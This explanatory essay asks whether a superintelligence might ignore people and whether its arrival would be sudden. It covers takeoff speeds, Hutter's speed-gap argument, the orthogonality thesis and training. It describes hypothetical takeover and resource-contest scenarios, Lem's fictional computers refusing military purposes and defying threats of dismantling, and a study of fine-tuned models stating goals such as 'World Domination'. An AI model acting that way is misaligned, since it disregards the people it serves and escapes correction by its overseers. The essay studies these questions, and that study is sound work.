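# Why a superintelligent AI might ignore people, and why its arrival might come as a surprise

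## The two claims and the terms they use

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people do with their minds, such as writing, programming, driving a car or proving a theorem. A superintelligence would be an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Writers who expect one often make two claims together. The first is that a superintelligence would give dealing with people very little priority. The second is that progress towards it could look slow for years and then happen mostly in a short final period, which would surprise nearly everyone.

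Such machines are closer than they used to be. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem open since the 19th century, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, which the rival company OpenAI released that September, can work alone for about 12 hours if it needs to succeed half the time, but for only 70 minutes if it needs to succeed 80% of the time, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026). Anthropic hands a growing share of its development work to AI agents, though no AI has yet built its own successor without people, as Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* noted in November.

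### Origins

The expectation that machines will quickly overtake people is nearly as old as the computer. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that machine thinking, once started, would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) puts this line near the start of a timeline of such arguments.

The word "singularity" came from another mathematician, John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir written after von Neumann's death, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) describes in one sentence a conversation they had about the accelerating progress of technology. Technology seemed to them to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam does not report that they discussed machines that think.

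The statistician I. J. Good (1962) thought the main difficulty in building an intelligent machine was to give it the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times more, but one with a baby Newton's would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a better one. Three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good gave the argument its standard form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no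 one did.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, combined Good's argument with von Neumann's word. In the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, he predicted intelligences greater than our own and said that what lay beyond them was as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. That passage is the earliest example in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *Singularity*. The entry also includes a 2001 interview in which Vinge explained that, unlike von Neumann, he saw the cause as the creation of something smarter than a human rather than technology in general. He stated his view at greater length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a talk for a NASA symposium, where he said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is four years from now.

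### Terms

Most discussions treat artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a milestone before superintelligence. AGI is an AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, not just in one field such as chess. There is no agreed test for it. Huxiu lists four incompatible definitions: OpenAI's is based on economic value, the researcher François Chollet's on how efficiently a system learns, Google DeepMind's on a profile of mental abilities, and Anthropic's on how much a system accelerates research. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, nor Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defined AGI when they spoke of it as having arrived in September 2026. AGI is also hard to measure because a system's score can depend on the software used with it. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must work out the rules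 of unfamiliar environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard connecting software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

*The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), distinguishes three levels of AI. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. Superintelligence is AI++. Two recent uses of the word are much weaker. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as 'superintelligence'* reports that President Trump ordered US federal agencies in 2026 to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and that the heads of Meta and Tesla took up the phrase on their earnings calls. And after the Riemann proof, Tesla's chief, Elon Musk, wrote that superintelligence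 had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds pick up in 20 hours of practice, as NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports. One proof, however great, is not evidence of the breadth that the definition requires, even if one objects that driving is hardly an intellectual task.

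*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. An *intelligence explosion* is a large acceleration of AI progress caused by AI improving AI, and it is only one way takeoff could happen. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh expected superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years without an intelligence explosion. He suggested that we might have to program much of its ability "painfully ourselves".

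"Singularity" has a strict sense and a loose one. In mathematics, a quantity has a singularity at a certain date if it passes every finite value before that date. Walsh's example is the function 1/(1 − t), which equals 10 at t = 0.9, 100 at t = 0.99 and 1,000 at t = 0.999, and has no value at t = 1. The function 2^t also grows without limit, but it equals only 2 at t = 1 and is finite at every later date. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter uses the strict sense in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), which defines a singularity as infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time, and an intelligence explosion as only a rapid rise far beyond human level. Vinge and von Neumann use the loose sense, in which a singularity is a time beyond which nobody can foresee human affairs, whatever the shape of the curve.

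Using "singularity" in the strict sense does not require believing that a machine's intelligence could become infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research group Forethought, treats the vertical line as a feature of certain models and expects real growth to stop following them at some point before the line. Chalmers prefers to use "singularity" for Good's explosion, but "intelligence explosion" already names that and is harder to misread.

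### The first claim: people hardly figure

The argument that a superintelligence would ignore people has three premises.

1. It thinks much faster than people do, and about other things.
2. Its goals do not mention people.
3. It does not need people.

Premise 1 covers two kinds of superhuman mind, which Vinge distinguished. A "weakly" superhuman mind is human-like but runs faster, while a "strongly" superhuman one differs in kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand dog years, would arrive at any human insight, and clearly thought it would not. A difference in speed alone strains conversation, because the faster side waits a long time for each reply. Hutter calls the fast minds insiders and the humans watching them outsiders. A difference in kind might leave the two sides with little to talk about even at the same speed.

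Neither would be enough without the other premises. A very fast AI whose goal was to look after people would wait for their slow replies, because it could learn from them how well it was doing. An AI with no interest in people would still have to deal with them if only they could supply its electricity. A contributor to the collection *comments on Vinge's Singularity* made this last point early on, accepting that minds beyond the Singularity might pass out of everyone's view but arguing that controlling physical power would still depend on dealing with the rest of humanity.

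An *indifferent AI* has goals that give no weight, for or against, to what happens to people. This is different from hating them, because an AI that hated people would count harm to them as a gain and so would have to attend to them closely.

A superintelligence that is indifferent to people could still harm them. A mining company may have no feelings about the village downstream and still ruin its water. Hutter describes two cases. In an inward explosion, the fast minds turn a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, and the humans outside see something that is merely "interesting". In an outward explosion, the computers take up more and more matter, and the humans lose a contest for resources and then run out of places to flee to. The computer world need not be more hostile to humans in the second case than in the first. Vinge reports a remark by the engineer Eric Drexler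 that makes a similar point about premise 3 without involving AI. Drexler suggested that, given sufficiently advanced technology, governments might decide that they no longer need citizens.

### The second claim: a late and sudden arrival

The argument for surprise also has three premises.

1. AI progress feeds on itself, because better AI helps to build better AI.
2. Bottlenecks hide this until late. While some necessary step still depends on people, that step holds back the whole, and gains elsewhere hardly show.
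3. Observers judge by what they have seen so far, and what they have seen is the slow part.

The first premise by itself would not lead to a surprise for anyone who had watched the feedback from the beginning and could plot a curve. The second explains why the curve looks ordinary, and the third explains why people make a wrong forecast from it. Vinge reached the same conclusion in 1993, though not by these steps. He expected talk of the singularity to become commonplace as it approached, but still thought the event would be a great surprise, "perhaps even to the researchers involved".

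People who know the field well disagree about premise 1. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started". The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman quotes and disputes this in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). He accepts that existing systems can improve parts of the machinery by which they learn, including algorithms used to train their own underlying models, but denies that this is close to a self-sustaining acceleration. He compares it with attempts to make life from ordinary chemicals. In seventy years of trying, chemists have produced many of the components but have never got them to keep one another going.

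*Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, named the bottlenecks that still keep models from greatly surpassing people in every field. He wrote that the bottlenecks are no longer intelligence but "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". If Wang is right, mundane obstacles may already be holding back a good deal of ability, though they won't necessarily be overcome all at once.

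The third premise depends partly on who is observing. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra describes what she calls a classic fast-takeoff view. On this view, AI improves AI inside the companies for some months, while batteries, materials and spacecraft improve at about the usual pace. Then technologies that would have taken human researchers centuries arrive within months, weeks or even days. Someone outside the companies who judged AI progress by physical products would have had very little warning.

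### Date, speed and smoothness

People often conflate three questions about takeoff: when it starts, how long it lasts, and whether progress is continuous.

Whether AI reaches roughly human ability in 2030 or 2060, the step from there to superintelligence could take a month or thirty years. Cotra suspects that many people who now worry little about AI expect AGI very soon but a very slow takeoff after it, so they sound as if they agree with people who are alarmed but expect something quite different.

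Writers measure the speed of takeoff in several ways, which Barnett (2020) collected in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*. For the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses the growth of the world economy, and calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would involve faster growth than today's, since the economy has lately doubled about every fifteen years, according to a figure from the economist Robin Hanson that Hutter quotes. Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate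 all of them. The same forecast can therefore count as fast on one measure and slow on another.

Smoothness describes whether progress happens without sudden jumps. Barnett calls a takeoff continuous if it roughly follows what one would have expected from past progress, and uses the researcher Katja Grace's measure of a break, which is the number of years of earlier progress that arrive at once. Smooth progress can still be very fast, since something that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold in a year without any jumps. Progress can also jump but be slow overall, as when one lucky insight brings ten years' progress overnight and decades of slow progress follow.

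Cotra and Piper, in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, argue that AI progress could be both smooth and steep. If a laboratory's AI could fully replace its staff, the laboratory could multiply its workforce 100,000 times, and if those AIs did AI research, they might produce vastly superhuman systems in under a year. Raemon (2024), in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, weakly expects a smooth takeoff to finish sooner than a sharp one, because AI contributes to AI research throughout a smooth takeoff but contributes little until near the end of a sharp one. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, also notes that when the two curves are drawn on the same graph, the "slow" one is higher at every point.

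The second claim is a claim about speed. It needs no particular date, and it needs no break in the curve.

### Either claim without the other

In the future Walsh describes, people build superhuman machines laboriously over decades. This would surprise few people who were paying attention, but the machines could still have goals that don't involve people. Barnett describes an even less dramatic possibility, "no takeoff", in which economic growth never becomes very high (he suggests a threshold of roughly 30% a year). He notes that this is compatible with superintelligent computers. In either case, the first claim could be true and the second false.

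Good, by contrast, expected an intelligence explosion and hoped for a machine "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Such an AI could take the whole world by surprise and then spend its time on what people wanted. An AI that hated people could arrive just as suddenly, and it too would focus its attention on them.

Evidence for one claim is therefore not by itself evidence for the other. But the claims are connected through premise 3 of the first. Chip factories and power stations run on human labour today, and a shorter final stretch may shorten the time during which an AI still needs people.

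## How thinking speed could end useful contact with people

The difference in thinking speed is the easiest part of the first claim to quantify. Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* gives the fullest account of how it might affect relations between AIs and people. He imagines a society of AIs in a virtual world like Second Life, running on computers that keep improving. Its first inhabitants, the insiders, could be simulated copies of human minds, while the outsiders are ordinary humans.

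### The view from outside

Robots in factories would have to make the computers, much as machines do now. Insiders would design better computers, and better machines to build them, at an ever faster pace. (Hutter expects this because each doubling in speed would take less time than the last, an idea that goes back to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff.) People think too slowly to contribute much, and before long they could only watch a huge transformation of matter that they did not understand.

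An inward explosion, in which the amount of matter stays fixed, ends at what Hutter calls computronium, the best computer that a given amount of matter can make. Outsiders lose touch gradually. At first they can record what happens and replay it in slow motion. But if the insiders live 1,000 times as fast as people, each day's recording contains 1,000 days of events, and anyone who watches all of it at a normal pace falls another 999 days behind every day. Later the insiders become too fast for the recording equipment, and outsiders can measure only coarse properties, such as how much heat the computers give off. Hutter doubts that outsiders would still connect these readings with intelligence. After "a brief period", he concludes, intelligent interaction becomes impossible, and the insiders' world resembles a black hole seen from a safe distance.

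Contact need not fade in the same way in an outward explosion, where computers multiply but get no better. Insiders could use the extra computers to run more minds rather than faster ones, and each could keep talking to people at an ordinary speed. Hutter thinks both kinds of growth are happening now, since there are more computers every year and they are also faster.

A sealed world is an idealisation. In his reply to Hutter, Chalmers says he thinks that even an inward explosion would probably have effects outside, though he agrees that outsiders are unlikely to observe all of it. For example, if insiders designed factories, the products would be evidence of their abilities.

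### Why it might look like noise

Hutter's second argument for the loss of contact comes from information theory. Compressing a file removes whatever a reader could have predicted. In English, the letter after a *q* is nearly always *u*, so there is little need to store it. Once nothing predictable remains, the file looks like a record of coin tosses. Insiders would have good reasons to compress their information, if only to save memory, so their society might look more and more like random noise from outside. Hutter adds that too much information can be useless. Nobody could learn anything from a library of every possible book, because picking out the right book takes as much information as writing it.

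*The Physical Limits of Communication*, by Lachmann, Newman and Moore, derives a similar result for radio waves and light. The transmission that carries the most information for a fixed amount of energy has the same spectrum as black-body radiation, the glow of an ideal hot object, and a receiver who does not know the format cannot tell the two apart. For a transmitter and a receiver of one square metre each, a metre apart, one watt could carry at most about 1.6 × 10²¹ bits per second. This is a thought experiment, and the paper gives no method for reaching the limit.

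Even a perfect signal of this kind might attract attention. *Interstellar communication. III. Optimal frequency to maximize data rate* (2017) points out that almost no natural source of light is a perfect black body, so a perfect one would stand out. Practical senders would also avoid frequencies absorbed by interstellar gas and dust, leaving sharp gaps in the spectrum.

The larger weakness is that the argument only gives a reason why people might fail to follow what insiders tell one another. A compressed file looks random to anyone without the right program, but its owner can still open it and read it aloud. Likewise, insiders who wanted people to understand them could write in English.

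### The view from inside

The insiders themselves might not notice an explosion. If everything in their world sped up 1,000 times, including their thoughts, their clocks and the virtual weather, a virtual day would contain exactly as many thoughts as before, and no measurement made within that world could reveal the change. The insiders would find out only if they could see the real world, where everything would seem to have slowed down. Hutter writes that people would look slower "but not dumber".

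In the extreme case, our world would slow down for the insiders until it practically stopped. Suppose that their speed relative to ours is 1/(1 − t), with t in years. By date t, they have lived through a number of years equal to the natural logarithm of 1/(1 − t), which is 2.3 at t = 0.9, 4.6 at t = 0.99 and 6.9 at t = 0.999. This number grows without limit as t approaches 1, so an endless future for them would fit into a single year for us. Hutter expects physics to prevent a true singularity of this kind, but a real computer could follow the curve part of the way.

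Chalmers thinks insiders would probably notice something, because a speed-up is unlikely to be so even. Some processes in their world probably would not have accelerated, and better algorithms would change how they thought as well as how fast.

Hutter also considers a mind that speeds up while its surroundings do not, which is the position of any insider who deals with people. Such a mind can think longer about each thing it observes, so its decisions are better reasoned, but they are less well informed because it observes less for each thought. He compares the reverse case, in which only the surroundings speed up, to having slow colleagues who suddenly become quicker, which would let you get more done.

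### How slow people would seem

If a person takes ten seconds to answer a question, a mind that runs 1,000 times as fast as a human one waits about 2.8 hours of its own time. At a million times human speed, the wait is about 116 days.

| Speed relative to people | A ten-second reply | A one-hour meeting | Eight hours' sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 2.8 hours | 42 days | 11 months |
| 10,000 times | 28 hours | 14 months | 9 years |
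| 1,000,000 times | 116 days | 114 years | 900 years |

When the reply comes, it contains little information. Information is usually measured in bits, and one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) found that speech carries about 39 bits per second in all the languages it compared. The study used recordings of ten native speakers in each of 17 languages reading short texts aloud (CNRS, *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, 2019). Speakers of some languages utter more syllables per second than others, but each syllable carries less information. Reaching 39 bits per second takes nearly eight syllables at 5 bits each, or about five at 8 bits each.

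Ordinary conversation is slower still, at about 13 bits per second for unscripted English, as Bergey and DeDeo (2024) estimated in *From "um" to "yeah"*. Their figure is lower because they used a language model to measure how predictable each word was from the preceding half-minute or so of conversation. For example, "protein" is a fairly rare word, but it is easy to predict at the end of a sentence about the health benefits of fish. The average word in their data carried about 4 bits and took about 0.3 seconds to say. A listener running 1,000 times as fast as the speaker would wait about five minutes for each word, and one running a million times as fast would wait about three and a half days.

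Hutter thinks a brain implant would help people keep up only for a time, because the biological brain can take in only so much. If someone kept adding artificial parts, those parts would do more and more of the thinking, and the person would in effect become an insider.

Measurements of human performance support him. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the information rate of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second across different activities. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, and English text contains about one bit per character. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded first inspect it for about 5.5 seconds and take in 65 bits, or about 12 per second. Since looking is no faster than typing, finger speed doesn't seem to be what limits the rate. Zheng and Meister predict that an implant from Neuralink, Elon Musk's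 brain-interface company, would carry no more of his thoughts than a telephone does. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) likewise suggests that the speed at which a person forms their next decision may not increase in step with the hardware.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports an objection to the figure of 10 bits by the researchers Sauerbrei and Pruszynski. They hold that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which they think carries most of a person's information. They may well be right, but conversation depends on deliberate thought, so this unconscious capacity would not make people any better at talking to machines.

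Information can also be valuable even when it arrives at a low rate. A message as short as "stop" can be important. Whether someone would like to move to another city is a single bit of information, but an AI may be able to get it only from that person.

### Lovelock's plants

James Lovelock, who originated the Gaia hypothesis, expected "cyborgs" to think and act about 10,000 times as fast as people. In his book *Novacene* (2019), he used the word to mean self-sufficient beings made entirely of engineered materials, and compared the gap between them and us to the one between people and plants, which he thought was about as large. He told BBC Science Focus that he based his estimate on signals travelling about 10,000 times more slowly along neurons than along copper wire. Signal speed is a rough guide at best, because the speed of a thought also depends on how many steps it takes and how much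 hardware is available to run it.

Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), an extract adapted from the book, includes Lovelock's view that negotiations between humans and cyborgs are "almost impossible to imagine". But he did not expect the cyborgs to lose interest in us. When someone asked him how they could care about life that ran at a ten-thousandth of their speed, he wondered why, then, people go to Kew Gardens, the botanical gardens in London. He also suggested that cyborg scientists might put live humans on display.

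By Lovelock's own comparison of people to plants, an AI that thinks much faster than we do could still give us a good deal of attention, though of a kind that few people would want. The comparison also leaves out our ability to answer questions, however slowly, which plants lack and which counts in our favour.

### A slow copy for talking to people

The long waits in the table matter only if a fast mind has to experience them, and software doesn't have to. A chatbot does no computing for a user while that user is typing, so a three-day wait for a reply is no more tedious for it than a three-second one. An AI could save a conversation, do other work and return when the answer arrived. It could also run a copy of itself at human speed to do the talking.

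The copy would be cheap to run. In the economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, the hardware cost of "ems", which are simulations of particular human brains, rises roughly in proportion to their speed. If AIs are similar, a mind that runs 1,000 times as fast as a human could run a human-speed copy of itself with a thousandth of the computing power. But a slow mind needs about as much memory as a fast one, as AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains. If memory makes up 1% of the cost of running the fast mind, the slow copy costs about 1.1% as much, which is the full 1% for memory plus a thousandth of the remaining 99%. A society with thousands of fast minds could easily afford a few such copies. Giving one to each of the world's eight billion people would be a serious expense, since it would take as much computing power as eight million of the fast minds, before counting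 the memory.

Hutter himself supplies most of this objection. He allows that insiders may slow down to talk to outsiders and pass them information as fast as they can digest it. He also expects virtual minds to be as easy to copy as software is today, and virtual lives to run at various speeds. If so, it is hard to see why speed would make intelligent interaction impossible. For that to happen, the insiders would have to be unwilling to make the effort or have nothing to say that people could understand.

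An AI that did anything in the physical world would need slow processes anyway, and people would be only one of many. Concrete takes the same time to set however fast the AI thinks, and a company of AIs that built factories would have to keep track of lorries, weather and building sites.

Even if the AI uses a slow copy, people still take ten seconds to answer. Suppose a fast mind is working on a task and needs a person's decision after every hour of its own time before it can continue. At 1,000 times human speed, that hour takes 3.6 seconds of real time, so each round takes 13.6 seconds, and the mind gets through the task about 265 times as fast as a person would. At a million times human speed, the hour takes a few thousandths of a second, but the round still takes ten seconds, so the work goes only about 360 times as fast as a person's. Nearly all of the additional speed is wasted. The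 AI could fill the gaps with other tasks, but if it wanted this one done soon, it would have a strong reason to stop asking.

Zheng and Meister foresee something similar on the roads. Today's roads suit drivers who process about 10 bits per second. Once the last human driver retires, engineers could rebuild them for machines that process thousands of bits per second, and people would then be too slow to use them safely.

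Hanson expects speed to have this effect even among minds of the same kind. In *The Ghosts Of Em*, he suggests that fast ems would come to think of slow ones as ghosts. One can talk to ghosts "with trouble", but they make poor allies, and it is usually wise to ignore them. He does not expect a moment when contact becomes impossible, though. In *Hutter on Singularity*, he points out that farming societies changed faster than the foragers around them, and industrial cities faster than the farmers around them. Faster change was harder for outsiders to understand, but there was no sharp boundary where understanding ended. These differences in speed were tiny next to a factor of 1,000, so the precedent is weak evidence about how much people would understand, but it does suggest that their understanding would decline gradually.

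### What slowing down would not fix

A slow copy of the AI would be of limited use if its ideas didn't fit human concepts. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* (2025) that people would find it hard to give a superintelligence sensible instructions even if it obeyed them, because it would probably have options that no human could have thought of. Nobody can give examples of such options, so he illustrates the problem with imagined memoirs by humans who serve ants.

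In the first memoir, the humans do jobs that ants can understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters. They never study the world, and when the ants begin to die in large numbers, the humans don't know what to do. In the second, the humans find killing anteaters so satisfying that they farm them to have more to kill, which the ants could neither have foreseen nor understood afterwards. Other humans are only allowed to give the ants information. They can tell the ants where to find food and where the predators are, but they can't explain infectious disease. Others may take only actions that ants would recognise, so they can lead a sick ant away from the colony but can't develop an antifungal. In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and decides to send some of them off at close to the speed of light.

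Ants are not especially slow, and speaking more slowly would not solve any of the problems humans would have in talking to them. A slow copy of a superintelligence could be in the same position with people as humans talking to ants about food and predators. It could tell people a great deal about things for which they already had concepts, but very little about anything else.

How much would fall into "the rest" is an open question. Conitzer considers the possibility that a superintelligence would understand each subject only about as well as a very talented person could after a lifetime of study. People could then still usefully weigh in on its decisions, with a lot of effort and help. He doubts that the gap would be so small, and notes that people still have little intuitive understanding of quantum physics a century after its development. The comparison with ants is probably too pessimistic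 in one respect, since people can state a general aim, such as staying healthy, and leave the method to someone who knows more, as patients do with doctors. But this works because patients know what health is, and such an aim gives little guidance about options that nobody has yet imagined.

A large difference in speed would make people poor partners in a superintelligence's own work, because the AI would lose most of its advantage whenever it waited for them. It could still answer people's questions or ask them what they want by running a slow copy of itself, which would take few of its resources. Whether it would do so depends on its goals.

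## Goals in which people play no part

Nick Bostrom set out the standard argument that a superintelligence's goals could be nearly anything in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which can serve any goal. One of his examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Greater intelligence would make this AI better at counting sand, but would not by itself make it care about the islanders.

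Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Some philosophers would add a much larger exception. They think that there are moral truths, and that anyone who fully understands them will want to act on them. A superintelligence might then work out that people matter and treat them accordingly. Bostrom replies that an AI could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp such truths, or could have other desires strong enough to override them. *The Domain of Orthogonality* disputes this, arguing that self-motivating moral truths would rule out a large share of the combinations of goals and intelligence. The objection has some force against a superintelligence in particular, which would by definition be better than us at nearly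 every intellectual task, and that seems to include moral philosophy. But an agent can understand a moral argument without being moved by it, just as plenty of people understand the case for giving more to famine relief and don't give.

Even if the thesis is true, it is only about what is possible. Bostrom notes that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a goal of one's choice would be easy, and Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) stresses how much depends on the words "could be" in his argument. *Arguing Orthogonality, published form* defends a narrower thesis, closer to engineering. It holds that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same is true of any superintelligence they could build directly or indirectly. This still leaves open which goals people will give these systems.

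Nobody picks an AI's goals at random from all possible goals, so even if most possible goals don't mention people, it doesn't follow that an AI probably won't care about them. To show that indifference is likely, one would have to say something about how AIs get their goals.

### Lem's military philosophers

The idea of a machine whose priorities differ from its maker's is much older than Bostrom's thesis. Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* traces it back to *Frankenstein* (1818), though Frankenstein's creature thinks about little except people. "Golem XIV", by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, is an early and full account of a machine that loses interest in its makers' purposes. Lem began publishing it in 1973, and the English text is in *Imaginary Magnitude*.

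Lem presents the story as a scholarly book from the year 2047. The American military has spent decades building computers to serve as strategists. Its engineers instil values in them, such as the national interest and obedience to the President. They build obedience into the machines' structure, so that it works like a basic human urge, instead of teaching the machines ethics as one would teach a person. A professor warns that such a machine may still cross an "axiological threshold" and question every principle instilled in it, and officials ridicule him.

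Then Golem XIV, faced with the annual plans for nuclear attack, announces its "total disinterest" in Pentagon doctrine and in America's position in the world. It doesn't change its mind when the military threatens to dismantle it. Another computer, Supermaster, declares that geopolitical problems are nothing compared with problems of ontology, the study of what exists. A third, Honest Annie, stops answering questions after nine months of education. The programme has cost $276 billion and produced computers concerned with philosophy rather than military strategy.

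Golem lectures at MIT, where its colleagues disagree about whether people interest it. One thinks they don't, because Golem knows that it can learn nothing essential from them. Another thinks they interest it a great deal, but as a species and not as individuals. However, Marginal Revolution's *How did Stanislaw Lem imagine advanced computer intelligence?* (2026) quotes a passage in which Golem shows some interest in individuals whose talent spans several disciplines, but none in mathematical talent, no matter how great. Honest Annie treats people the way someone working at a desk treats flies, brushing them away, hitting back harder if they return, and never wondering about their motives.

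The orthogonality thesis contradicts the witness in the story who testifies that the highest intelligence cannot be the humblest slave. Bostrom also argues that an agent normally has a reason to protect its final goals, because it is less likely to achieve them if it stops wanting to. An AI whose final goal was to defend the United States would therefore try to keep that goal, however intelligent it became. If Bostrom is right, Golem's engineers never gave it the goal they intended. They built a machine that obeyed until it reached a certain level of ability, and mistook it for one that wanted to obey.

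### Four reasons to attend to people

An AI could pay attention to people because it values them, finds them useful, finds them interesting or feels bound to them. It would give people little priority only if all four reasons were absent or weak.

To value people, an AI would need a final goal that refers to them and keeps referring to them as the AI's understanding grows. If developers trained it to get good ratings from its users, for example, it might come to value the ratings, which it could one day produce without any users. A goal that really was about people would probably last, if Bostrom is right that an AI would protect its goals. But the AI still might not talk to people much. Lem's Golem can model the person it is talking to and predict what they will say long before they say it. An AI with this ability could look after people very well and rarely ask them anything.

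People are useful to an AI as long as they can supply something it needs more efficiently than any alternative can. At present they can supply labour and information about what they want, but an AI has little use for that information unless it already cares about their wants or has to trade with them. Usefulness can lead an AI to attend closely to people, but only while it needs what they supply.

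People would interest an AI only if it were curious and still had something to learn about them after studying them for a long time. Golem's colleagues disagree about this. A mind that already had every book and recording might think it had enough material. Curiosity also doesn't guarantee kindness, since biologists have closely studied fruit flies for over a century without benefiting the flies.

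An AI could feel bound to people if moral truths motivated it, or if it had made them a promise. Bostrom describes an agent that makes keeping its commitments one of its final goals, so that others can safely make deals with it. An AI might do this while it still needed people, and then keep its word after it stopped needing them. But this works only if people can check that the AI has adopted the goal, and nobody can yet reliably determine an AI's final goals from its inner workings.

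### Does training make indifference unlikely?

Bostrom wrote in 2012 that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values. This may well be true if an engineer has to write the goal by hand, but developers make today's language models differently. They first train a model to predict enormous amounts of human writing, much of it about what people do, want and fear, and then train it to behave in the ways they have chosen. In OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, faithfulness to human intent has since October 2026 been the foundation of the listed values, which also include care and human agency. In its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them to care about the people they talk to and about humanity as a whole.

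Bostrom suggests several ways to predict a superintelligence's goals. One is to consider what its designers intend and how competent they are. Another is to consider what motives it might inherit, if it is a digital copy of a human brain. Language models are not copies of brains, but they inherit a good deal from human writing, and their designers intend them to serve people. It would therefore be surprising if this process produced an AI with no concern for people at all.

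The main reply is that training rewards behaviour, and different goals can lead to the same behaviour. If one new employee wants to help customers and another wants a promotion, they may act identically for a year. They would act differently if treating customers badly could get them promoted. A superintelligence would have many options that never came up in its training. Its developers might also have trained it much more on mathematics, programming and engineering than they train today's models, and that work rarely involves people.

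Further training can also undo what earlier training achieved. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) describes models that became misaligned after extra training on trivia or computer code. When asked what they would do with complete freedom, they gave answers such as "World Domination" and "To create chaos". As the title indicates, their self-descriptions shifted again when researchers realigned them. The values are therefore easy to change in either direction. When training goes wrong today, it can produce something like a villain from human fiction. That is bad, but an AI that wants world domination still has an interest in people, unlike one that only wants to count grains of sand.

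On balance, training makes indifference to people less likely than one would expect from the orthogonality thesis alone. How much less depends on whether trained values would survive a very large increase in ability, and nobody has yet observed such an increase.

### What models do without a task

One way to look for a model's own priorities is to give it no task. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) told agents (language models that can take actions) that they had no task and could do what they wanted. They could store notes and message a human operator, who did little more than reply. Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten rounds per run.

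In seven of the 18 runs, the agent invented a project. In one of these, OpenAI's o3 designed an algorithm based on how ants lay scent trails. In four runs the agent experimented on itself, and in seven, including all three runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, it philosophised about its own nature. Contact with the operator ranged from an average of 0.7 messages per run for o3 to 8.3 for Claude Sonnet 4. No agent asked for greater abilities or tried to continue beyond the end of its session.

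Most of these agents seem to have been more interested in ideas or in themselves than in people, but their instructions pushed them that way by describing them as designed for "continuous exploration" and telling them to choose what to explore. They also had only one person to talk to, who usually did not start conversations.

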